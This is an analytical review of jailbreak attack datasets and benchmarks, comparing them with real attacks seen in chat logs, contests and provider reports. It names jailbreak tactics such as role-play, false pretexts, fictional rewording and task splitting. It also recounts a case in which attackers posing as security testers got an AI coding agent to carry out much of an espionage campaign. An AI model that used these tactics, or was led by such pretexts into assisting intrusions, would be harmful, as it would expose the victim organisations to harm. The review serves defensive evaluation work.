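# Building Red-Team Datasets for Jailbreak Robustness: Does Coverage of Real Attacks Matter?

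## What attack datasets are and what they measure

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a fraud or a weapon. A jailbreak is an input written to get such help anyway by changing how the request is presented. An attack dataset is a collection of jailbreaks, or of the requests behind them. Developers use these datasets to teach models what to refuse and to measure how often a model gives help it should have refused.

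Researchers wrote or generated most of the well-known attack datasets, while the attacks on a deployed chatbot come from its users. This raises the questions of whether the datasets resemble the attacks that deployed systems receive, and whether closing any gap makes models harder to jailbreak. The answers can differ, because a dataset can match real traffic closely and still leave out the most effective attack.

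### The request and the tactic

The harmful request is what the attacker wants from the model. The tactic is how the attacker disguises or pushes that request. Tactics include role-play (asking the model to answer as a fictional character), giving a false professional pretext, translating the request into a less common language, and splitting a task into steps that each look innocent. Someone who wants a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into giving away a password) is making the same harmful request whether they ask for one outright or claim to be a security trainer who needs an example.

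Researchers use different terms to separate a harmful request from the tactic applied to it. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls the request a forbidden prompt, which a jailbreak method turns into a jailbroken prompt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes the request as *P* and the tactic as a transformation that maps *P* to a new prompt *P′*. A direct request is the special case in which the transformation changes nothing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, classifies harms and attack mechanisms separately because an attacker can use the same mechanism for any harm and many mechanisms for the same harm.

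Attacks can be arranged in a grid, with kinds of harm down the side and attack families along the top. An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same tactic or come from the same method. The attack distribution is how often each cell of the grid occurs in a given setting, and it may differ between a public chatbot, a coding assistant and an academic benchmark. A dataset can cover one side of the grid well and the other poorly, for example if it contains five hundred different harmful requests that are all asked plainly, with no tactics.

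Results depend on both the requests and the attacks in a dataset. Maple and colleagues gave 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first plainly and then reworked with a range of attacks. With the attacks, the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. These percentages are rough, because the team's automated judge wrongly marked 37.9% of safe responses as violations when checked against human labels. The error rate must have been lower in the full run, where the judge flagged fewer than a fifth of all responses, so the size of the error in the published figures is unknown.

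### Two uses and two defences

The same attack prompts can serve as safety training data or as a benchmark. Developers train a system on them to teach it to refuse or flag harmful inputs, while testers run them against a finished system and score the results. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) published a collection of working attack prompts for testing and suggested that developers could also train on it. But if a model has trained on the prompts that later test it, a good score may reflect little more than familiarity with those prompts. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) therefore set aside 410 of its 510 harmful behaviours as a test set and barred developers from tuning on them, or on anything with the same meaning.

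The data shape two kinds of defence, which Mazeika and colleagues call model-level and system-level. A model-level defence changes the model itself. In safety training, developers train the model on harmful inputs paired with the response they want, usually a refusal, until it declines such inputs. A system-level defence adds protection around the model without changing it. The main example is a detector, which flags attacks so that the system can block them. A detector can be a separate classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. Detectors can check inputs, outputs or both, and the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences the same way.

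Mazeika and colleagues described filtering as the most widely used defence in production in 2024. They argued against relying on it alone, because a jailbroken model can help the attacker get past an output filter, for instance by writing its answer in code, and they favoured combining filters with trained refusals. The two defences need different training examples. Refusal training needs a good response to each attack, while a detector needs prompts labelled as attack or benign, with enough benign ones to learn to tell the two apart.

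### The early public benchmarks

Four public sets from 2023 and 2024 underlie much of the later work.

- **AdvBench.** Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built it to test an automated attack of their own. It has 500 harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions (Souly and colleagues later counted 520 prompts).
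- **HarmBench.** Mazeika and colleagues collected 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Their aim was to standardise automated red-teaming, in which programs attack a system on its owner's behalf in order to find its failures.
- **StrongREJECT.** Souly and colleagues assembled 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, with a scoring method that asks how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused.
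- **JailbreakBench.** Chao and colleagues paired 100 harmful behaviours with 100 benign ones on the same topics, and added the store of attack prompts and a public leaderboard.

The sets overlap. AdvBench supplied 18% of the harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench and about 10% of the prompts in StrongREJECT. A further 27% of the JailbreakBench behaviours came from HarmBench and a related 2023 competition. As late as October 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on 50 requests from AdvBench, even though earlier critics had found that set repetitive. All four sets are essentially lists of harmful requests. The tactics mostly come from whichever attack methods a researcher runs on the list, so a reader can infer little from a benchmark's name about which columns of the grid a given test filled.

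### Attack success rate

The usual result of such a test is an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge (a person or a model) scores as having obtained harmful help. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate for a given behaviour as the number of successful test cases divided by the number tried.

The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three models, for 150 combinations of request and model. A judge that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success found 144 successes (96.0%). A language model that followed the StrongREJECT scoring instructions found 4 (2.7%). When they read the final responses from one of the models, 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. Studies also differ in what they count. Chouldechova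 and colleagues point out that many published rates give the share of harmful requests for which the attacker eventually succeeded. When the attacker has many tries, that share can be far higher than the share of attempts that succeed.

Even with a perfect judge and one try per request, a success rate describes a model under a particular set of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as an estimate, like a survival rate in a clinical trial, and an estimate needs a stated population. They ask jailbreak researchers to specify what counts as success, the distribution the harmful requests come from, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If researchers leave these out, two rates may differ only because they describe different populations.

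The dependence on the attack mix is easy to write down. If family *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of the attacks and succeeds at a rate *sᵢ*, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where the shares add up to one. This is a weighted average. The success rates belong to the model and its defences. The weights come from whoever chose the attacks, whether that was a benchmark's designers or the users of a live service.

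Maple and colleagues found that 18.65% of responses across all the attacks were unsafe, compared with 11.08% for the plain requests. The rate was 35.7% for role-play and templates, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding tricks and several other categories. The designers had chosen attacks to represent the categories of a taxonomy. If they had included more role-play, the overall rate would have been higher for the same models.

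### One model, three figures

Suppose a model faces three families of attack. In this invented example, direct requests succeed 1% of the time, role-play 10% and split-up tasks 40%. A benchmark might contain equal numbers of each, while the attacks the model receives in real use might be 90% direct requests, 9% role-play and 1% split-up tasks.

| Attack family | Success rate | Share in equal mix | Adds to the average (points) | Share in traffic mix | Adds to the average (points) |
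|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1% | one third | 0.33 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Role-play | 10% | one third | 3.33 | 9% | 0.9 |
| Split-up task | 40% | one third | 13.33 | 1% | 0.4 |
| **Attack success rate** | | | **17%** | | **2.2%** |

An attacker who knows which attack family works best and uses only that one succeeds 40% of the time. The rates of 17%, 2.2% and 40% are all correct for the same model.

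The 2.2% rate is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to know how much harm to expect from current traffic, but it holds only while the mix of attacks stays the same. If split-up tasks grew from 1% to 11% of attacks, replacing direct requests, the rate would rise to 6.1% with no change to the model.

The three rates in the second column measure robustness to each known family better than any average does. Averages can also misdirect repairs. A team that judged its work by the traffic average would fix role-play first, because halving its success rate, from 10% to 5%, would lower the average from 2.2% to 1.75%. Cutting the success rate of split-up tasks from 40% to 10% would lower the average only to 1.9%, although that repair removes most of the model's worst weakness.

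Robustness to the worst attack is a separate measure, which security researchers studied before chatbots were common. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested image classifiers against several kinds of manipulation. They compared the average error across the kinds with the error against an adversary who picks the worst kind for each image, and judged the second measure more natural for security. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) links the average to an attacker who picks a type of attack at random, and the worst case to one who picks the most effective type.

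An attacker who chooses the best tactic for each request can succeed more often than one who uses a single family of tactics. If each tactic either works or fails on a given request, the size of the gain depends on how much the families overlap. The attacker still gets 40% if role-play and direct requests succeed only where split-up tasks also do, but gets 1 + 10 + 40, or 51%, if the three families succeed on entirely different requests. Tramèr and Boneh also showed that mixing two manipulations can defeat an image classifier more often than choosing freely between them. This suggests that attackers who combine tactics could do even better, though the figures for images should not be applied to text. The 40% also covers only families that somebody has thought to test, so it is a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

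None of these rates measures how much harm a successful attack does. Maple and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity, so a rare but severe attack can pose more risk than a common one. Suppose a success with a split-up task does 100 times as much damage as a success with either of the other families, perhaps because only patient attackers with serious aims use this method. A hundred attacks in the traffic mix then do 0.9 + 0.9 + 40 units of harm, and split-up tasks account for about 96% of it despite being 1% of the attacks. A developer worried about mass-casualty weapons may reasonably spend most of its effort on attacks that rarely appear in its logs.

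Coverage is the share of an attack distribution made up of kinds of attack that a dataset contains. In the example, a dataset of direct requests and role-play covers 99% of the traffic and two thirds of the equal mix, but it contains no attacks from the family that succeeds 40% of the time. This omission matters less if a model that learns to refuse the first two families also gets better at refusing the third, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

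## What attackers do in deployment, and what the records leave out

Measuring how well a dataset covers real attacks requires a record of those attacks. The companies that run the big chatbots have the fullest records but publish little from them. Outsiders rely on four sources, each covering a different group of people: chat logs from free research services, prompts posted online, contests, and providers' reports of misuse they caught.

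### Public chat logs

The largest public logs come from researchers who gave people free access to chatbots in return for the transcripts. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, collected from some 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million, collected between April and August 2023 on a site where visitors could try 25 models.

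Most of the harmful traffic that automated filters found in these logs was sexual. OpenAI's moderation tool classified 88.51% of WildChat's toxic user messages as sexual. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flagged 54,427 conversations, 62% of them for sexual content. The tool's other categories were harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. None of the five is meant for fraud or hacking, so it could easily miss a polite request for a phishing email.

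The filters also disagree with each other. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's tool and an open-source classifier called Detoxify over the same user messages. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of the messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the team checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so either tool alone misses many toxic messages.

Many WildChat users pasted in jailbreaks copied word for word from the internet. The seven most prominent templates appeared 9,845 times, which is just under 1% of the log even if every appearance was in a separate conversation. The most common template depends on whether we count uses or users. One for writing explicit sexual stories had the most uses, 3,903, but they came from only 211 users. "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which tells the model to play a character with no rules, had 2,337 uses from 531 users. An attack distribution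 weighted by attempts therefore partly reflects the behavior of a few very persistent users.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to counting blunt and disguised attacks in these logs. The researchers labelled 10,166 opening messages sampled from two weeks of traffic to a public demo of Vicuna, an open-weight model. They judged 7.10% of all the messages toxic and 1.75% to be jailbreaks, which they defined as toxic queries that use harmless-looking text to trick the chatbot. Roughly a quarter of the toxic messages therefore used a disguise. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because the sample is almost entirely English and leaves out any attack that developed after the first message. The annotators also skipped 4,668 messages that an automated filter had scored as very unlikely to be toxic, which could have included polite harmful requests.

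The people in these logs are also unusual. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their service drew technical people and members of the Reddit forums where its address circulated, and that anonymity attracted users with more toxic interests. WildChat's users also had to agree twice that the researchers could publish what they typed, which gave anyone planning a serious crime good reason to go elsewhere.

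The rate of flagged messages also varies by model. On the LMSYS site, 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B contained a flagged user message, compared with 2.8% of conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat. Vicuna-33B gave a flagged reply in 6,721 of those 7,083 conversations, and Llama-2 in 53 of 831. Users may have moved to the model that complied. Scripts may also explain part of the gap, since Zheng and colleagues saw signs of near-identical prompts being submitted in batches. If users do move, traffic to a weakly defended model is a poor guide to the traffic a well-defended one will get.

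### Jailbreak-sharing sites

Copied templates come from forums and prompt-sharing sites. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags users had given them.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. But 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active posted 36 over 250 days and adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts into 131 clusters by similarity of wording. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average, while the 11 larger ones lasted 208 days and reached seven sources.

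These sharing sites contain what people thought worth showing to others, so they leave out blunt requests and most failed attempts. The posts also give little indication of how often a template is used. One that hundreds of people paste into a chatbot thousands of times may appear in a collection once. Most templates are posted without the harmful request that users will later add, so Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 390 forbidden questions to test theirs. Sharing sites therefore help fill in the attack families (the columns of the grid) but provide very little information about the harms (the rows).

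Shen and colleagues also found Discord users asking others not to repost their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One cluster of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. A collection built only from open websites would have picked it up months late, and other clusters may never leave private channels.

### Contests and bug bounties

In a red-teaming contest, the organisers choose the participants, the target and the goals. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included drawing out biased statements, obtaining harmful information and making the model reveal a hidden word. The team collected 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, counting each branch of a dialogue separately. They labelled each conversation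 by hand with the techniques it contained. The attacks succeeded in 185 conversations (13.6%).

Their taxonomy has seven attack families. Two further labels cover plain requests and ready-made trigger strings from earlier research.

| Label | What the attacker does | Conversations | Share of all | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Uses role-play, a story or an innocent-sounding purpose | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
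| Goal conflict | Sets other instructions against the safety rules | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request or splits it up | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters, insists or threatens | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Builds up to the request, or plants false examples in the conversation | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes the spelling, script or language | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
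| No technique | Asks plainly | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks | Pastes in ready-made trigger strings | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most conversations combined several techniques. This also makes the success rates harder to interpret, since one success counts for every family in the conversation. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Students succeeded 48% of the time on one task, which asked them to get round an arbitrary restriction, so a family they used often on that task will look stronger than it is. The rate for plain requests is based on only seven successes, and the rate for automatic attacks on twelve. It is reasonable to conclude that disguise helped against this model, but the ranking of the families is much less certain.

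The contest is more useful for showing how much the setting affects the mix of attacks. Only 8% of its conversations used no technique, while about three quarters of the toxic messages in ToxicChat had no disguise. The two studies count different things, but such a wide gap is unsurprising because the contest's students were told to attack, while ToxicChat's users typed whatever they wanted. The students also had no use for the answers, so their persistence is weak evidence of how persistent a fraudster would be.

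Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report attacks, are even more selective, because payment usually depends on the attack being both new and successful. The reports are valuable for repairing a system, but they leave out the failed attempts and copied templates that make up much of ordinary traffic.

### The study of 2.2 million conversations

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) pooled six public collections to test whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversations. About 90% of the 2,224,629 conversations came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The rest came from ShareGPT (a site where users posted their chats), a crowdsourced dataset, and two red-teaming contests at the DEF CON hacker convention.

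The team labelled the conversations automatically, using toxicity scores. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages scored above 0.5 (36,288 conversations), as a failed jailbreak if only the user's did (73,941), and as normal otherwise (2,114,400). The team then drew a sample of 103,981 conversations, spread as evenly as the data allowed across sources and labels, and measured the complexity of the users' messages. The measures included length, readability, vocabulary variety, compressibility, how well a small language model could predict the text, and how closely each turn followed from the last.

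To compare two groups on one measure, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

Here *X* is the value for a random message from one group and *Y* the value for a random message from the other. Delta is 1 or −1 if every message in one group scores higher than every message in the other, and 0 if neither group tends to score higher. The mean over 36 comparisons was 0.016, which Creo and colleagues call negligible. Ignoring ties, a delta of that size means that one group scores higher in 50.8% of random pairs and the other in 49.2%.

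That mean is weaker evidence than it looks, because positive and negative differences cancel out. The largest difference between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations was 0.20, for length, and the next largest was −0.18, for variety of vocabulary, yet these two average 0.01. The individual differences are better evidence, and they show that the groups are similar given these labels. Of the 36 differences, 33 were smaller than 0.15 in either direction, and even the largest corresponds to a split of only 60 to 40.

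The labels are the main weakness. A polite request for dangerous help is labeled normal, as is a polite, helpful answer to it, while an insult or an explicit sexual message is labeled an attempted jailbreak even if the user tried no jailbreak tactic.

In Lin and colleagues' data, 1,000 opening messages would include about 71 toxic ones, of which 17 or 18 would be jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and 10.5% of the jailbreaks, while Google's Perspective tool caught just 1.2% of the jailbreaks. Including false alarms, OpenAI's tool would flag about ten of the 1,000 messages. Only two of those would be jailbreaks, and the other 15 or 16 jailbreaks would pass as normal. These figures are only a rough guide to the larger study, which used OpenAI's scores for LMSYS-Chat-1M and Detoxify for most of the rest. But if its proportions were similar, the study mainly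 compared toxic chat with other chat.

Shen and colleagues found that prompts users had tagged as jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about one and a half times the length of other prompts on the same sites. These jailbreaks are polished templates, so they are no more typical of all attacks than toxic messages are. But they show that whether jailbreaks look different from other prompts depends on how a study selects them.

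Creo and colleagues also report that the toxicity and complexity of user messages barely changed over time, while the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way, which they attribute to model updates. They infer that human-written jailbreaks have reached a ceiling, contrary to the usual picture of an arms race. This trend comes only from WildChat, which covers about thirteen months on one free service. The measures also don't distinguish between tactics, so average length and vocabulary could easily stay level while attackers replaced one template with another. In the same period, Shen and colleagues saw two new clusters appear after May 2023 and the original DAN cluster stop spreading after October.

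The two DEF CON contests differed from each other more than most of the other sources did, with a delta of −0.45 for length, although both drew on the same community. The rules and tasks of a contest may therefore shape its prompts at least as much as the people who enter. In most of the contest and ShareGPT conversations that the team inspected by hand, users were asking general questions or trying out the system rather than attempting jailbreaks.

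### What providers report

Providers can see things that no public log contains, such as an account's activity over weeks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented skilled attack. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

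The attackers claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told the model that it was helping with defensive tests. They had also built software that split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered detection.

Both tactics were ordinary. Giving a request an innocent purpose was the technique that the students in Rome used most often on its own, and 36 of the 48 tried it. Their taxonomy also lists splitting a task into pieces. The espionage group's skill lay mostly in the software around the model, its choice of targets and its persistence, so a study that looks for sophisticated attackers in the wording of single messages may miss such a group. For example, a routine-sounding request to check a server would probably get a low toxicity score and an average complexity score, and Creo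 and colleagues' method would classify it as normal conversation.

This source also calls for caution because Anthropic is describing an attack on its own product, and its report includes none of the prompts, so outsiders cannot check how the model responded to them. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how Claude is used. It suggests that attackers probably use other leading models in the same way, which is plausible, but the report contains no evidence from other providers.

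More recent reports cover more people. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques intruders use. They question whether technical sophistication or the number of techniques used is a good measure of how dangerous someone is. A summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

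That percentage describes what banned users wanted, which is the harm side of the grid. ATT&CK classifies what intruders do to their victims' systems, so the mapping does not show whether these users asked the model plainly, pasted in a template or invented a pretext. The total also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic did not catch, who used another company's model, or who ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

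Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The attackers range widely in skill. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, highlights an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Anthropic's 2025 report of the same title described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Case studies like these show that such attacks happen but not how often, because a company picks cases that will interest or warn its readers.

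### Blunt, copied and skilled attacks

On public chatbots in 2023 and 2024, most of the recorded abuse was blunt and much of it was sexual. A steady minority of it used copied templates. Skilled attackers also use commercial models, but no source gives the counts needed to calculate their share. The public logs come from plain chat services, so they contain no agent sessions like those in the 2025 espionage campaign.

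Pooling the sources would not produce the missing shares. Suppose that kind of attack *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of all attacks, and that a given source records such an attack with probability *rᵢ*. Its share of the record is then

$$q_i = \frac{w_i r_i}{\sum_j w_j r_j}$$

Researchers see only *qᵢ*. To recover *wᵢ*, they would need to know at least the relative recording probabilities, which nobody has measured for skilled attacks.

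A hypothetical example shows how much two records of the same traffic can differ. Suppose 90% of attacks are blunt, 9% are copied and 1% are skilled. A provider catches half of the blunt and copied attacks but only 5% of the skilled ones, so skilled attacks make up 0.1% of its records. It then publishes a report describing every skilled attack it caught and one in a thousand of the other attacks it caught. About half of the published cases are skilled, compared with 1% of actual attacks.

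How common an attack appears also depends on whether one counts groups, accounts or prompts. The espionage campaign was one operation by one group, but at its peak it involved thousands of requests. It is negligible in a count of groups but a noticeable part of a day's attacks in a count of prompts.

A provider could do better than any of these sources by having people read a random sample of its traffic, including conversations that no filter had flagged, and record both the request and the tactic. This would give good estimates for common attacks but less reliable ones for rare attacks. If 10,000 random conversations contained no skilled attack, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that would allow for about 3,000 skilled attacks daily. The estimate also assumes that readers recognise skilled attacks,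 and someone shown a single task from the espionage campaign might well have passed it as ordinary technical work.

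## How far public benchmarks resemble real attacks

A researcher can check a benchmark by comparing it with a sample of real attacks on the same set of features. Six features are practical to measure, and each comparison can expose a different problem.

| Feature | What to measure | Problem it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Frequent words and phrases | Test prompts that state a harmful purpose more openly than attackers do |
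| Duplication | Share of prompts with a near-copy in the same set | A few requests that count many times in the average |
| Tactics | Hand labels for the tactics in each prompt | Attack families that are missing or over-represented |
| Turns | User messages in each conversation | No attacks that build up gradually |
| Languages | Share of prompts in each language | Languages in which nobody has tested the defences |
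| Harm types | Hand labels for the harm requested | Kinds of harm that the test leaves out |

For tactics, languages and harm types, the comparison produces two lists of shares. If category *i* makes up a share *bᵢ* of the benchmark and *wᵢ* of real attacks, the distance between the lists is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |b_i - w_i|$$

*D* is the share of the benchmark that would have to move to another category for the two lists to match. In the earlier invented example, *D* between the equal mix and the traffic mix is 0.57. Changing the mix alone can change the attack success rate by at most *D* times the difference between the highest and lowest success rates, which is 0.57 × 39 = 22 percentage points here. The actual change, from 17% to 2.2%, was about 15 points.

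If a benchmark's mix of attack categories differs from real traffic, anyone can correct the average using the real proportions, provided the designers publish a success rate for each category. A missing category is harder to correct for because there is no rate to reweight. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tried 16 attack methods on GPT-5.2 and found an average success rate of 4.7%. One method, an automated search that keeps revising its prompts, succeeded 41.8% of the time. Without it, the average would have been about 2.2%, and the other results would have given little hint of the weakness.

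Wording also needs its own comparison, because two sets can match on every category and still differ within them. A polite request for help with a fraud and a crude one belong to the same row of the grid, but a model may refuse only the crude one.

### Wording and duplication in AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, audited the wording and duplication of AdvBench and the text-only standard part of HarmBench. They listed the most frequent words, word pairs and word triples in the two sets combined. Openly incriminating language dominated these lists, including phrases about stealing confidential information, committing identity theft and not getting caught. They call such phrases triggering cues, because a model trained for safety can learn to refuse prompts that contain them.

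To measure duplication, they converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar each pair of prompts was, with 1 meaning identical. Over 45% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-copy with a similarity of at least 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99 or above. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its prompts counted as duplicates at the same threshold, against 3.5% for the maths problems. Some of this difference may be due to length, since maths problems usually run to several sentences and can vary more than one-line instructions.

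When Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-copies, at a threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 prompts to 207. This has a modest effect on sampling error. For a success rate of 4%, the 95% margin widens from about ±1.7 points with 520 independent prompts to ±2.7 with 207. The larger problem is that the requests with the most copies get the most weight, so a model that reliably refuses one much-repeated request raises its score with every copy.

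Duplication is weaker evidence that the benchmarks are unrealistic. Golchin and Wetter also cite it, because they expect real attacks to be unusual and carefully made, but real traffic contains many copies too, including thousands of pasted templates in WildChat. AdvBench's duplicates still bear little resemblance to those copies, because AdvBench mostly repeats harmful requests with no tactic, whereas WildChat's users were repeating tactics.

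### Rewording the requests

Golchin and Wetter then tested how much the incriminating language affected refusals. They instructed GPT-5.1 to replace this language with neutral wording and move the requests into invented settings while keeping their original aim. They sent the original and reworded requests to ten models and repeated the test on StrongREJECT after removing the prompts it shares with AdvBench.

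| Benchmark | Requests | Mean success rate, original | Mean success rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

These figures come from a single rewrite of each request. When the team let GPT-5.1 revise its failed rewrites, the rates rose further, to between 90% and 100% for every model on every benchmark.

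The original scores were also a poor guide to how the models compared on the reworded requests. On HarmBench, the original success rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 36.0% for Grok 4. After rewording, GPT-4o had the highest rate of the ten models, at 89.0%, and Grok 4 was at 80.0%.

Golchin and Wetter conclude from these results that the benchmarks do not represent real attacks and make models look safer than they are. This conclusion combines two claims, that models' refusals depend heavily on how a request is presented and that attackers rarely write the way the benchmarks do. The experiment supports the first claim much better than the second.

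Golchin and Wetter state that even minimally skilled attackers rarely use such overt language, citing earlier work on deception and computer security, but they did not check this against chat logs. About three quarters of the toxic messages in ToxicChat used no disguise, which gives some reason to doubt the claim. This evidence is not conclusive, because an insult or a sexual message can be blunt without resembling AdvBench's requests for criminal instructions. A direct test would count the triggering cues in harmful requests from a log and compare the rate with AdvBench's. Skilled attackers probably avoid such wording, as the espionage group in Anthropic's 2025 report did, but they may be a small share of all attackers.

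The claim about models also needs care, because the rewriting both removed the cues and added a fictional setting, which is itself a jailbreak tactic. The published results do not separate the two effects. The team could have separated them by comparing neutrally worded requests without fiction to fictional requests that kept the original wording. If fiction accounts for most of the effect, the experiment is better described as adding an attack family to benchmarks that contained mainly plain requests. Familiarity may also have contributed. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models to refuse its prompts specifically.

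Moving a request into fiction can also change how harmful the answer is. A plan for a crime in an imaginary city may leave out the details that make the real crime difficult. To account for this, Golchin and Wetter counted a response as a success only if their judge rated it both unsafe and practical in the real world after reasonable adjustments. But in every round, the judge rated an average of 98% to 100% of the unsafe responses as practical. Either the rewriting preserved nearly all the practical detail or the standard was too easy to meet. Experts could find out which by trying to use the answers or comparing them with what a search engine provides.

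GPT-5.1 was both the rewriter and the judge. Three human experts checked 100 of its verdicts, and it agreed with their majority view 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because if about 88% of the sampled responses were unsafe, as in the full results, a judge that called every response unsafe would have agreed with the experts about 88% of the time. Even so, errors of this size could not explain a rise of 80 points. If every disagreement were a false alarm, the success rate on AdvBench would still be well above 70%. The more serious uncertainty is whether the experts and the model were both too generous about fictional answers.

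When an attack transforms a request, an automated judge's verdict can depend heavily on which version of the request it is given. Hong and colleagues had one judge assess the same saved responses twice. It marked 83% to 94% as harmful when given the attack prompt as context, but only 3% to 18% when given the original request. Golchin and Wetter judged responses against the original aim of each request, which should make it harder for an irrelevant answer to count as a success.

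Both work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI and stands to gain if developers decide that the free benchmarks are inadequate. An independent replication would therefore be more valuable than usual, but Labelbox's interest is no reason to dismiss the results, particularly as the paper includes the prompts and settings needed to repeat the experiment.

A low attack success rate on AdvBench shows that a model refuses openly worded requests. Such benchmarks are also commonly used to estimate how often a model will refuse the same requests from someone who words them a little more carefully, and the evidence is strong enough to reject that use.

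### Detectors on published and new prompts

Detectors may have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available detectors on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. The public prompts included plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, jailbreaks collected online, and ordinary conversations. Most of the new prompts gave the request a professional pretext, such as research or corporate security.

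Young measures accuracy as the share of all prompts, harmful and benign, that a detector classified correctly. Every detector for which the study gives separate figures was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public set, but it also fell the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Accuracy exaggerates these falls because benign prompts made up about 38% of the public set (500 of 1,300) but only 7% of the new one (10 of 145). A detector that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a fall of 31 points, even though it caught no attacks in either.

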